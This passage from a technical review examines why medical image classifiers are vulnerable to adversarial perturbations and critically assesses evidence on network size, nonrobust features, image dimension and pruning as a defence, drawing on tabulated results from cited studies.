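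Measured robustness also depends on the surrogate. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared many surrogates and found that adversarially trained ones consistently produced more transferable examples than ordinary ones. The malaria study's 81% comes from a single surrogate, and a better one might lower it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends a surrogate as similar to the target as possible, trained on the same data. If the defence adds layers to a standard network, that network is a good choice. The paper also suggests attacking several surrogates at once and using images that the surrogates misclassify with high confidence.

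Transfer tests also check white-box results. The attacker computes the adversarial images on another network, so masked gradients in the target do not hinder the attack. If transferred images fool a network more often than a white-box attack does at the same perturbation budget, the white-box attack is not working properly and the robust accuracy measured with it is too high.

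## Why medical image classifiers are easy to fool

In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019, published in a journal in 2021), Ma, Niu and colleagues argued that medical image classifiers are easier to fool than classifiers of everyday photographs for two reasons. Medical images are full of biological texture that distracts the network from the disease, and the networks have many more parameters than their tasks need. The argument for pruning and attention modules draws on this explanation. If they are right, pruning should help by removing the excess parameters, and attention modules by reducing the distraction.

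### The evidence for texture and excess parameters

Ma and colleagues took a ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights and trained it separately on three two-class tasks: diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and melanoma in skin images. They ran four white-box attacks with L∞ budgets from 0.2/255 to 5/255. The attacks were FGSM, PGD, the basic iterative method (PGD without the random start) and a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that stays within a fixed budget. The table gives accuracy in per cent at a budget of 1/255.

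| Attack | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0 | 94.0 | 87.6 |
| FGSM | 1.2 | 1.9 | 30.0 |
| Basic iterative method | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| PGD | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Carlini-Wagner (L∞) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The attack could change each pixel by at most one grey level if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Ma and colleagues scaled theirs from −1 to 1, so the limit may have been only half a grey level. The X-ray network was also a poor classifier before any attack, with an AUC of 0.61. Its accuracy was still 94%, probably because most of the X-rays showed no disease and the network could be right most of the time by nearly always predicting "no finding".

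To explain the results, Ma and colleagues first drew saliency maps, which show how strongly the loss responds to each pixel. On some medical images, the sensitive regions were much larger than on ImageNet photographs and included areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. They thought this explained the results only partly, since everyday photographs can have complex textures too.

Ma and colleagues gave more weight to network size. The features in a middle layer of the ResNet-50 looked simple for medical images and complex for photographs, which suggested to them that the medical tasks did not need such a deep network. They then plotted the loss around individual images. One axis of each plot followed the attack direction computed from the network itself, and the other a direction computed from separately trained surrogates, with steps of up to 8/255 along each. The loss rose very steeply around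 the medical images but stayed fairly flat around the photographs. They concluded that a network too complex for its task had produced a sharp loss landscape, where a small change to the image causes a large rise in loss.

This evidence does not show that excess parameters are the cause. Ma and colleagues used ResNet-50 throughout and never trained a smaller network for comparison. The steep loss also mostly restates the attack results, because the loss has to rise quickly if a change of one grey level can flip the diagnosis. Steepness also depends on the scale of the class scores. Multiplying all the scores by ten leaves every prediction the same but makes the loss surface steeper, as happened with defensive distillation.

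Mądry and colleagues are cited for the link between sharp losses and oversized networks, but their own experiments suggest that larger networks are more robust. With ordinary training, wider networks resisted one-step attacks better than narrow ones, and under adversarial training with PGD, the smallest networks failed to learn anything useful.

Long training is another possible cause. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, found that training after the training loss has stopped falling can still improve test accuracy but severely damages robustness. Ma and colleagues trained for 300 epochs, or passes through the data, which may partly explain why their networks were fragile.

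### Are medical images really more vulnerable?

Ma and colleagues did not attack an ImageNet network themselves to get their figure for natural images. They wrote that attacks on ImageNet and on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 often need a budget above 8/255, and cited Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. That experiment differed from theirs in several ways:

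- The 8/255 figure is for targeted attacks. Kurakin and colleagues made the network output the class it considered least likely out of 1,000, while Ma and colleagues accepted any wrong answer.
- Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by one grey level per step and took few steps, about ten at a budget of 8 and two or three at a budget of 2. Ma and colleagues took 20 to 40.
- The smallest budget that Kurakin and colleagues tried was two grey levels, and FGSM already halved the network's accuracy there. Their results cannot show what one grey level would do.

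Other evidence suggests that ImageNet networks are also fragile at very small budgets when an attack can succeed with any wrong label. DeepFool's 0.19% perturbation on GoogLeNet is a typical change of roughly 0.001 per value, or a quarter of a grey level, for an image whose pixel values average about 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale. DeepFool changes some pixels by more than that, so the figure is not an L∞ budget, but it is far below eight grey levels.

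The number of classes also matters. Ma and colleagues trained further X-ray networks on three and four classes and attacked them at 0.3/255. Accuracy under FGSM was 16% with two classes, 10% with three and 3% with four. Adding masses and nodules as classes also made the task harder, lowering accuracy without an attack from 94% to 84%. Even so, the trend implies that an untargeted attack should be easier on a 1,000-class ImageNet network than on a two-class medical one, so a fair comparison would match the class counts.

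A budget of 0.3/255 is too small for a real attack on an ordinary image file, because rounding to whole grey levels would restore the original values. Results at budgets this small only measure how sensitive a network is.

Image size makes comparisons with CIFAR-10 especially misleading. An L∞ budget of ε can shift a linear score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. In the argument behind FGSM, this sum grows in proportion to d, the number of pixel values. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected that argument by accounting for the smaller starting weights used when there are more inputs. These weights usually have a variance proportional to 1/d, so their average absolute value shrinks as 1/√d and the sum of their absolute values grows as √d.

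Suppose the weights are random with variance 1/d, where d is the number of values in the image. An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and the absolute values of its weights add up to about 44. An image of 224 by 224 has 150,528 values, and the sum is about 310. At ε = 0.01, the attack can shift the score by 0.44 for the small image and by 3.1 for the large one, although the scores are equally large on average. The possible shift grows in proportion to the image's side length, here by a factor of seven.

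Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the same √d growth for many fully connected and convolutional networks before training, regardless of layout. The proof does not cover ResNets. To test whether the effect persists after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained networks with equal numbers of parameters at each size. The larger images contained no new information and accuracy stayed the same, but the sum of the absolute gradients grew with √d and the networks became easier to fool. Adversarial training weakened this dependence and eventually removed it, at about the point where accuracy began to fall.

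Joel, Umrao and colleagues (2021), in *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models*, came closer to a controlled comparison. They trained one architecture, VGG16, on three kinds of cancer image and two standard non-medical datasets, and applied the same attacks to each. The image sizes and class counts still differed. The table gives percentage accuracy under PGD.

| Images | Side in pixels | Classes | No attack | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.002 | ε = 0.004 |
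|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung CT | 224 | 2 | 75.4 | 41.8 | 26.9 | 25.6 |
| Mammogram | 116 | 2 | 76.4 | 45.4 | 27.7 | 23.9 |
| Brain MRI | 224 | 2 | 93.6 | 61.4 | 24.3 | 6.4 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 32 | 10 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 10 | 86.1 | 85.3 | 81.9 | 71.9 |

Image size could account for much of the gap. Joel and colleagues report that PGD needed a budget above 0.01 to make the CIFAR-10 network misclassify most images. Images 224 pixels wide are seven times wider than CIFAR-10 images, so the √d rule predicts a budget of about 0.0014 for them. The MRI network's accuracy fell below 50% between 0.001 and 0.002, as predicted. The CT network was roughly twice as fragile as image size would suggest, and the mammogram network three times, but both started at about 75% accuracy, so a smaller drop took them below 50%. The calculation is rough because the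 √d rule was proved for untrained networks.

The two non-medical sets also differed greatly from each other. The MNIST network withstood perturbation budgets of up to about 0.07 before it misclassified most images, seven times as much as the CIFAR-10 network, although both sets had the same image size and number of classes. How medical images compare with "natural images" therefore depends on which non-medical set is used.

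*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, still repeats the figures from Joel and colleagues as evidence that medical systems are less stable. Hasan and colleagues repeat other explanations from earlier surveys, including standardised images, similar backgrounds and scarce labels. Medical networks clearly fail under very small perturbations, but it is still unclear whether they fail at smaller ones than comparable networks for photographs. A fair test would use the same architecture, image size, class count, training-set size and attack for both.

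### The effect of network size

Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, ran the experiment that Ma and colleagues had left out. They compared five networks: ResNets with 8, 20, 32 and 50 layers, and CBR-LargeT, a plain network with five convolutional layers. They trained each from random weights on three datasets:

- 5,863 chest X-rays, labelled as pneumonia or normal
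- about 17,800 skin images, labelled as melanoma or not
- 84,495 OCT scans of the retina, in four classes

Rodriguez and colleagues trained each network ten times, with a different split of the data each time. They then attacked about 150 test images per class with white-box FGSM and 20-step PGD. The table shows average accuracy in per cent after ordinary training, at the attack budgets where they found the largest gap between the most and least robust networks.

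| Images and attack | CBR-LargeT | ResNet-8 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray, no attack | 96.4 | 97.4 | 97.5 | 97.4 | 96.9 |
| X-ray, FGSM, ε = 1 | 88.8 | 24.6 | 15.1 | 5.8 | 9.4 |
| X-ray, PGD, ε = 1 | 88.4 | 15.1 | 7.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Skin, no attack | 96.4 | 95.5 | 95.0 | 95.1 | 95.2 |
| Skin, FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 92.8 | 66.3 | 49.4 | 53.2 | 49.1 |
| Skin, PGD, ε = 0.1 | 92.6 | 53.3 | 38.2 | 41.8 | 43.6 |
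| OCT, no attack | 96.3 | 95.5 | 95.0 | 95.1 | 95.2 |
| OCT, FGSM, ε = 2 | 88.6 | 63.9 | 63.0 | 67.9 | 68.7 |
| OCT, PGD, ε = 2 | 78.4 | 55.9 | 35.2 | 38.0 | 36.1 |

On X-rays, CBR-LargeT's accuracy stayed at 88% under an attack that cut ResNet-50's to below 1%. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore advise medical developers who cannot add a defence to choose the smallest network that performs well enough on clean images.

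Rodriguez and colleagues scaled pixels from 0 to 1 but tested budgets up to 10, which would let an attacker replace the whole image. They state their budgets for adversarial training in 255ths, so ε = 1 most likely means 1/255, or one grey level. If so, the budget for skin images is a tenth of a grey level, and saving the image in an ordinary file would undo the attack. Each of the four ResNets also has the same clean accuracy, to two decimal places, on skin images and OCT scans, which suggests a copying error in one of the rows.

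CBR-LargeT is the simplest of the five networks because it has the fewest layers, but it probably has more weights than some of the networks it beat. Comparing it with the ResNets therefore does not test the effect of parameter count. Its filters are seven by seven pixels, and their number doubles at each layer from 32 to 512, which gives about 8.5 million weights in the convolutional layers. ResNets with 20 and 32 layers, in their usual design for small photographs, have fewer than half a million. CBR-LargeT also has no shortcut connections and shrinks its feature maps after every layer, and either difference could affect robustness.

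The four ResNets make a better comparison because they share a design. ResNet-8 was the most robust of them under PGD on all three datasets, but robustness did not decline steadily with depth. ResNet-50 did slightly better than ResNet-20 on skin and OCT images, and the results varied by around 10 percentage points or more between training rounds. Under FGSM on OCT scans, the two deepest ResNets did best.

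Rodriguez and colleagues did not rule out gradient masking. Their results pass one check, since PGD lowered accuracy at least as much as FGSM in every case. But both attacks use the network's own gradients, and PGD can stall when a network is extremely confident. The study included no transfer attack, no attack without gradients and no loss that ignores the scale of the class scores, any of which might have lowered CBR-LargeT's 88% accuracy. Testing CBR-LargeT on the images that fooled ResNet-50 would have been a simple transfer attack. The attacks also targeted the least likely class, which makes no difference with two classes but makes the attack harder on the four-class OCT scans, so the networks look more robust.

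Adversarial training changed the ranking. Rodriguez and colleagues retrained only the four ResNets this way, with perturbation budgets of 3/255 for X-rays, 1/255 for skin images and 10/255 for OCT scans.

| Images and attack | ResNet-8 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray, no attack | 94.0 | 88.3 | 84.9 | 89.9 |
| X-ray, PGD, ε = 10 | 82.1 | 74.1 | 73.0 | 61.1 |
| Skin, no attack | 88.1 | 89.6 | 88.0 | 89.6 |
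| Skin, PGD, ε = 1 | 82.4 | 74.5 | 80.0 | 74.9 |
| OCT, no attack | 78.1 | 71.0 | 62.8 | 88.7 |
| OCT, PGD, ε = 4 | 47.3 | 62.6 | 57.1 | 68.0 |

ResNet-8 was still the most robust on X-rays and skin images, but on OCT scans it came last and ResNet-50 came first. OCT had the most images, the most classes and the largest training budget, so the task may have needed ResNet-50's extra capacity, as Mądry and colleagues would predict. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest instead that the network with the best clean accuracy will usually be the most robust. The most robust networks on X-rays and OCT scans fit that pattern, but on X-rays ResNet-50 had the second-best clean accuracy and the worst robust accuracy.

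Saliency maps offer only weak support for the idea that networks are fragile because they respond to irrelevant parts of an image. After ordinary training, CBR-LargeT responded mainly to the diseased region, while ResNet-50 also responded to irrelevant areas. After adversarial training, ResNet-50's maps were more concentrated than ResNet-8's, yet ResNet-8 was more robust on two of the three datasets.

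Studies of everyday images do not show a consistent effect of size either. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) found that wider networks had smaller gradients and better resisted gradient-based attacks such as FGSM, but were more vulnerable to the Carlini-Wagner attack, so the extra width did not make them truly robust. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene. Attacks affected a 1.5-megabyte network about as much as a 513-megabyte one, and neither the largest nor the most accurate network was the most robust.

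### Fragile patterns that help with diagnosis

Another explanation is that images may contain patterns, called nonrobust features, that predict the diagnosis well but that a tiny change can reverse. Ordinary training teaches a network to use any pattern that improves its accuracy, so it learns these along with the visible signs of disease. An attacker then only has to alter the nonrobust features.

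*Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether medical images contain such patterns by adapting an experiment that Ilyas and colleagues ran on everyday photographs in 2019.

1. Train a network on the original images and keep the training images that it classifies correctly.
2. For each of these, pick a target class at random and use 100 steps of PGD, with an L∞ budget of 4/255, to make the network predict that class.
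3. Relabel the altered image with the target class.
4. Train a new network on the relabelled images only.
5. Test it on the original, unaltered test images with their correct labels.

To a radiologist, the new training set would look like the old one with random labels. An X-ray of a healthy lung might be labeled "pneumonia", and only the faint pattern that PGD added would consistently match the label. If the new network still diagnoses unmodified images better than chance, it must have learned from such patterns, and they must also occur in the original images.

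Mouton and colleagues ran the experiment on five MedMNIST datasets, using 32 by 32 pixel images and WRN-16-8, a wide ResNet that started from random weights. The new networks beat chance on all five. Balanced accuracy was 59% on microscope images of colon tissue in nine classes, where guessing would give 11%, and 82% on chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, where guessing would give 50%.

AutoAttack at 4/255 reduced the new networks to almost zero accuracy, as it did the networks trained normally on the original images. Whatever the new networks had learned was therefore fragile, which makes it less likely that they had learned something a doctor would recognise from faint traces of real disease added by PGD.

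Mouton and colleagues then used TRADES to train networks to rely less on fragile patterns. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises a network when its predictions for an image and an attacked copy of it differ. The table gives the balanced accuracy of these networks in per cent.

| Dataset | Images | No attack | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | Colon tissue under a microscope | 76.1 | 57.5 |
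| PneumoniaMNIST | Chest X-rays | 83.7 | 73.9 |
| OctMNIST | OCT scans of the retina | 72.6 | 59.0 |
| OrganSMNIST | CT slices of organs | 73.7 | 67.9 |
| BreastMNIST | Breast ultrasound | 74.8 | 64.8 |

Making the classifiers robust lowered their accuracy on clean images by 2 to 12 percentage points. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 76.1% on colon tissue and from 82.9% to 72.6% on OCT scans. With a budget of 8/255, the drop was slightly larger and the overall pattern was the same.

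The robust networks were more accurate than the normal ones on images with ordinary damage, except for pneumonia X-rays. Mouton and colleagues tested them on MedMNIST-C, which adds blur, noise, contrast changes and compression to the test images. Average accuracy on damaged OCT scans was 61% for the robust network and 28% for the normal one, and on damaged colon images it was 46% and 25%. A hospital whose scanners or settings vary might therefore accept a robust network's lower accuracy on clean images. However, Mouton and colleagues did not test images from different hospitals or check whether training on damaged images would close the gap.

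The results show that nonrobust features help medical networks reach their usual accuracy, and that these networks can be fragile even without large images. They do not explain why medical networks would be more fragile than others, since the same experiment had already worked on photographs. They also do not rule out a role for network size, because Mouton and colleagues used only one architecture. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that ResNet-50 is fragile because it learns more nonrobust features than CBR-LargeT. A large network might have more capacity to learn them.

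### What the explanations predict for pruning and attention

If excess parameters make medical image classifiers easy to fool, pruning should move the decision boundary farther from the images without adversarial training. Even AutoAttack should then require larger perturbations to fool a pruned network than to fool the original, provided both have the same clean accuracy.

If the nonrobust-feature account is right, pruning that preserves clean accuracy should bring little benefit. Such pruning keeps the weights that help the network predict, and some of those weights detect fragile patterns, so the pruned network's accuracy should still fall to near zero under a strong attack at 4/255. Pruning could help if it happened to remove those weights first, but the network would then probably lose some clean accuracy, as the adversarially trained networks did.

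If the texture account is right, an attention module that makes a network ignore irrelevant regions should also make it harder to fool, because changes there will no longer affect its output. The √d rule gives a rough estimate of the benefit. If a module perfectly restricted the network to a tenth of the pixels, the largest shift an attacker could cause would fall by a factor of √10, or about three, so a network that previously failed at one grey level would then fail at about three.

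The nonrobust-feature account gives less reason to expect attention modules to improve robustness, because fragile patterns can lie inside the lesion as well as around it. An attention module trained only for accuracy on clean images will strengthen whatever features predict the label, including fragile ones. The module also computes its scaling factors from the image, so a white-box attacker can change which features it emphasises.

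## Pruning and resistance to attack

Developers usually prune a network to save memory and computing time, but Ma and colleagues' explanation implies that pruning should also make it harder to fool. Researchers have tested this idea most thoroughly on handwritten digits and everyday photographs, and their results depend heavily on the attack and on how the network was trained.

### Removing weights, filters and layers

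Unstructured magnitude pruning removes single weights, on the assumption that a weight close to zero contributes little. It usually works as follows.

1. Train the full network, known as the dense network, until its loss stops falling.
2. Rank the weights by absolute value, either within each layer or across the whole network.
3. Set the smallest ones to zero and hold them there with a mask, a list of zeros and ones that multiplies the weights.
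4. Retrain the remaining weights from their current values, a step known as fine-tuning.
5. Stop, or go back to step 2 and remove more.

Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle (2021), in *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries*, removed half of the remaining weights in each round, so six rounds left one weight in 64. A weight's size is easy to measure but only roughly indicates how much the weight matters. The ideal mask would give the lowest loss of all masks that keep a given number of weights, but a network with millions of weights has too many possible masks to try.

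In filter pruning, the developer scores each filter, for instance by adding up the absolute values of its weights, and deletes the filters with the lowest scores. Deleting a filter also removes its output map, so the next layer loses the weights applied to that map. Suppose two successive layers have 64 filters each, and every filter has three-by-three weights for each of 64 input maps. Deleting six filters from the first layer removes 3,456 weights from each layer. This makes the network smaller and faster, whereas unstructured pruning leaves scattered zeros that ordinary hardware cannot exploit well.

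Layer pruning removes entire blocks of layers. It suits ResNets because a shortcut connection still carries the block's input forward after the block is removed. A plain network such as VGG16 has no such path. Filter and layer pruning both end with fine-tuning, which matters for security as well as accuracy. In their review, *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*, Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023) conclude that omitting fine-tuning strongly weakens robustness.

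Developers can combine pruning with quantisation, which shrank the malaria classifier without removing any weights. In *HYDRA*, Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020) removed 99% of a network's weights and stored each remaining weight in 8 bits. Quantisation lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point, with or without an attack.

Sparse activations are zeros in a network's features that differ from image to image, while a pruned weight is zero for every image. In *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tested sparse activations separately by penalising large features during training. In a small digit classifier, raising the share of zeros before the last layer from 45% to 76% increased accuracy under FGSM from 29% to 40%, but at 95% zeros accuracy was only 21%. Despite its name, stochastic activation pruning, a defence from 2018, drops features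 at random and does not remove weights. Sehwag and colleagues note that it loses its robustness against an adaptive attacker.

A developer could also train a small network from the start. It may be the same size as the pruned network, but it never has the extra weights that can make training easier.

### The argument from redundant weights

The case for pruning as a defence assumes that a trained network has unnecessary weights, that these weights put images close to the decision boundary, and that removing the smallest ones moves the boundary away from the images.

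Good evidence supports the first premise, at least for accuracy on clean images. Merkle and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The network classified 85.6% of test images correctly with all its weights and 82.4% after pruning to one weight in 64.

The other two premises concern distance to the boundary. Let M be the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others. If the margin changes roughly linearly around an image x, the distance is

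distance ≈ M(x) / ‖∇M(x)‖

DeepFool uses the same approximation at each step. It uses the gradient's L2 norm for L2 distance and the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components for L∞ distance.

If redundant weights enlarged the gradient without adding to the margin, they would put images closer to the boundary, and pruning them would help. But pruning can shrink both the gradient and the margin. An image with a margin of 10 and a gradient norm of 100 is 0.1 from the boundary. If pruning halves the gradient norm, that distance grows to 0.12 when the margin falls to 6, but shrinks to 0.08 when the margin falls to 4.

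The two-pixel classifier with weights (3, −4) and a score of 1 shows when pruning helps. If we add a thousand pixels with small weights, half of them 0.01 and half −0.01, and the new pixels all have the same value, their contributions cancel and the score stays at 1. But an attacker who changes every pixel by ε in the worst direction lowers the score by 7ε through the two large weights and by 10ε through the thousand small ones. The L∞ distance to the decision boundary is therefore 1/17, or about 0.06. Pruning the small weights raises it to 1/7, or about 0.14.

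The L2 distance stays at about 0.2. The squares of the thousand small weights add up to only 0.1, compared with 25 for the two large ones, so pruning the small weights lowers the norm only from 5.01 to 5.

| Classifier | Score | L∞ distance | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the thousand small weights | 1.0 | 0.059 | 0.200 |
| Pruned, score unchanged | 1.0 | 0.143 | 0.200 |
| Pruned, score falls to 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.057 | 0.080 |

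The last row describes an image in which the thousand pixels held a faint pattern that supplied 0.6 of the score. Pruning discards that pattern, which leaves the image slightly closer to the boundary in L∞ and much closer in L2. In this example, pruning helps against L∞ attacks only if the score stays above 7/17, or about 0.41. Against L2 attacks, almost any loss of score makes the classifier easier to fool.

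Real networks differ from this example in ways that could change the result. Retraining alters the remaining weights, which may restore the margin but can also enlarge the gradient. Removing a weight in the example prevents the attacker from using one of the pixels, but removing a weight from a convolutional filter does not, because the filter slides over the whole image. The formula also uses only the gradient at the starting point, while the gradient of a nonlinear network changes on the way to the boundary.

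### Digits, from linear classifiers to small networks

Guo and colleagues found nearly the same pattern in real linear classifiers. They trained ten classifiers to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, then repeatedly removed a third of the remaining weights and retrained. Accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.1 tended to rise as the classifiers became sparser. The average L2 distance required for a DeepFool attack did not rise, and it fell from 2.010 to 2.001 after the first round.

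Guo and colleagues expected nonlinear networks to become more robust in both norms. In support, they proved that an upper bound on the expected value of the Lipschitz constant falls as a network loses more weights. This constant is the fastest rate at which the margin can change as the image changes, and it replaces the gradient norm in a version of the distance formula that gives a guaranteed distance. The proof covers only the formula's denominator and does not show that pruning preserves the margin. It also assumes that pruning removes weights at random, whereas magnitude pruning removes the smallest, and it leaves out retraining.

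In experiments on four networks for digits and small photographs, both measures rose with moderate pruning and then fell. Guo and colleagues also tested two very sparse digit networks that other work had already compressed: LeNet-300-100, which has two hidden layers of 300 and 100 units, and LeNet-5, a small convolutional network.

| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy under FGSM | Average DeepFool distance (L2) |
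|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100, dense | 0% | 26.6% | 1.39 |
| LeNet-300-100, pruned | 98.2% | 38.2% | 1.11 |
| LeNet-5, dense | 0% | 78.9% | 2.72 |
| LeNet-5, pruned | 99.1% | 67.9% | 1.74 |

The pruned LeNet-300-100 looks more robust under FGSM and less robust under DeepFool. The toy example can explain part of this, because removing many small weights helps most in L∞. It does not explain the one-fifth drop in L2 distance, and that drop suggests that pruning also reduced the network's margin. The two columns also measure different things, and FGSM's single step can overstate robustness.

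Guo and colleagues did not use a PGD attack. They also report that their ResNets withstood some DeepFool attacks and that later iterations achieved little. Since DeepFool does not limit how far it can change an image, these failures suggest that the attack did not work properly on those networks.

### Pruning without adversarial training

Jordao and Pedrini (2021), in *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, argued that pruning could defend a network with little computation because it needs only clean images. They pruned three networks trained on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned each for 200 epochs. With 10% of its filters removed, ResNet56's accuracy under FGSM at 8/255 rose from 21.6% to 25.3%. Removing layers instead raised it by 3.2 percentage points, but removing both filters and layers raised it by only 0.4. Filter pruning raised MobileNetV2's accuracy by 0.6 points and lowered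 VGG16's by 2.2.

These differences do not fit the redundancy argument well. In their usual forms for CIFAR-10, ResNet56 has fewer than a million weights and VGG16 has about 15 million, yet of the two, only VGG16 became easier to fool. Jordao and Pedrini suggest that deeper networks benefit more from pruning, which is a different explanation from excess weights.

The gain in ResNet56 may not come from removing particular filters either. Jordao and Pedrini also retrained the pruned architecture from new random weights. Under one of two training schedules, it gained 3.64 points over the original network, almost the same as the 3.68 points from pruning and fine-tuning. The fine-tuned network also trained for 200 more epochs than the unpruned one, which could explain some of its improvement. In a third test, they removed one filter at a time without retraining. For 80% of the filters, this raised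 FGSM accuracy and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than one point. They counted any increase, however small, so many of the increases could be due to noise.

FGSM is the only gradient-based attack in the study, and it is too weak to support a claim of robustness. *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that PGD, on the same photographs and at the same budget, reduced the accuracy of ordinarily trained ResNets to 0.00% at every network size. A few points of accuracy gained under FGSM would therefore probably disappear under an attack with more steps.

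Chen and colleagues tested a pruned network on adversarial images computed on an unpruned one. Jordao and Pedrini ran transfer tests in both directions. Their pruned ResNet56 had 32.7% accuracy on FGSM images computed on the unpruned network, well above the 25.3% in the white-box test. The attack was also weaker in the other direction, where the unpruned network correctly classified 33.9% of the images computed on the pruned one. The images worked less well because the two networks differed, and a tester who tried only the first direction could mistake this for a benefit of pruning.

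Merkle and colleagues ran a much stronger set of white-box attacks, including PGD with 40 steps. They compared nine pruning methods on four architectures, all with ordinary training, and computed each attack on the pruned network itself. The table shows the percentage accuracy of their ResNet-18 on Imagenette, with unstructured pruning across the whole network.

| Attack | Dense | 1/2 of weights left | 1/4 left | 1/8 left | 1/16 left |
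|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 86.0 |
| PGD, L∞ 0.5/255 | 55.2 | 56.9 | 56.3 | 52.4 | 42.8 |
| PGD, L∞ 1/255 | 34.8 | 37.7 | 34.7 | 25.8 | 15.8 |
| Brendel-Bethge, L0 of 70 | 47.7 | 48.4 | 46.2 | 38.7 | 25.1 |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 of 15 | 47.7 | 46.4 | 48.2 | 47.3 | 39.1 |

The Brendel-Bethge attack starts from an image of another class and moves along the decision boundary toward the original. Removing half of the weights raised accuracy under PGD by up to three percentage points, or about eight of the 256 test images. Merkle and colleagues averaged each result over five training runs, so this small gain may be real.

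Heavier pruning clearly reduced robustness, but clean accuracy did not show it. With one weight in eight left, the network was most accurate on clean images, but its accuracy under PGD at 1/255 had fallen by nine points. A developer who keeps pruning until validation accuracy drops would not notice this loss. The pattern is close to what the nonrobust-feature account predicts.

The L2 results are harder to trust. Merkle and colleagues found that some pruned networks beat the dense one under the Carlini-Wagner attack, even at high compression. But the dense network's figures are inconsistent across attacks. PGD cut its accuracy to 34.8% while changing each pixel value by at most 1/255. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that change has an L2 size of at most about 1.5 on the 0-to-1 scale. A good L2 attack with a budget of 10 on that scale should lower accuracy at least as much, yet the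 reported accuracy is 61.9%. Either the L2 budgets use another scale or the attack was too weak. Merkle and colleagues also assumed that pruning does not cause gradient masking and used only gradient-based attacks.

In their review, Pavlitska and colleagues found conflicting studies on whether pruning makes networks more robust to attack. In an unpublished 2018 workshop submission, Wang and colleagues reported that pruning made networks less robust to FGSM and that neither the dense nor the pruned networks withstood PGD. Pavlitska and colleagues judge that the two studies that found a benefit, by Guo and colleagues and by Jordao and Pedrini, offer much more evidence, but they point out that neither study used PGD.

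### Pruning adversarially trained networks

Adversarial pruning aims to make an adversarially trained network smaller without losing its robustness. Its methods use adversarial examples to choose which weights to remove, to retrain the rest, or both.

HYDRA, a pruning method by Sehwag and colleagues, gives every weight an importance score that is initially proportional to the weight. The network makes predictions using only the highest-scoring weights. Training keeps the weights fixed and adjusts all the scores to reduce the loss on adversarial examples, so a small weight can survive if removing it would make the network easier to fool. After 20 epochs, HYDRA deletes the lowest-scoring weights and fine-tunes the rest on adversarial examples.

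On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained VGG16 had 82.7% accuracy on clean images and 51.9% under PGD at 8/255. After HYDRA pruned 90% of its weights, these accuracies were 80.5% and 49.5%. At 99% pruning, they were 73.2% and 41.7% with HYDRA, compared with 63.2% and 34.1% with magnitude pruning. Pruning 99% of the weights with HYDRA lowered both accuracies by about ten points, which was a fifth of the original robust accuracy but only a ninth of the clean accuracy.

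Whether pruning lowers robust accuracy faster than clean accuracy depends on the task and on whether the loss is measured in percentage points or as a share of the starting value. Ye and colleagues pruned filters during adversarial training. When they cut a wide digit-classification network to a sixteenth of its filters per layer, clean accuracy fell by 2.8 points and robust accuracy by 6.9. The same cut to a ResNet for CIFAR-10 lowered clean accuracy by 18.5 points and robust accuracy by 11.3, each slightly less than a quarter of its starting value.

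Ye and colleagues also compared pruning with training a small network from scratch. The table gives the accuracy of their ResNets on CIFAR-10, both on clean images and under PGD at 8/255. Width is proportional to the number of filters in each layer.

| Final width | Trained at that width | Pruned from twice the width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.2 / 34.4 | 64.5 / 37.9 |
| 2 | 71.2 / 42.5 | 73.2 / 43.1 |
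| 4 | 77.4 / 45.0 | 78.1 / 45.5 |
| 8 | 77.3 / 47.3 | 81.8 / 48.0 |

Pruning always did better, but by less than one point of robust accuracy except in the smallest network. The difference was larger on digits, where the two smallest networks learned nothing under adversarial training and scored 11.35%, the share of 1s in the test set. Pruning a network four times as wide down to the smallest size gave 96.2% clean and 89.4% robust accuracy. Extra weights thus seem to help a network find a robust solution, even if it can do without many of them afterwards. This counts against the second premise of the redundancy argument, that extra weights are a source of weakness.

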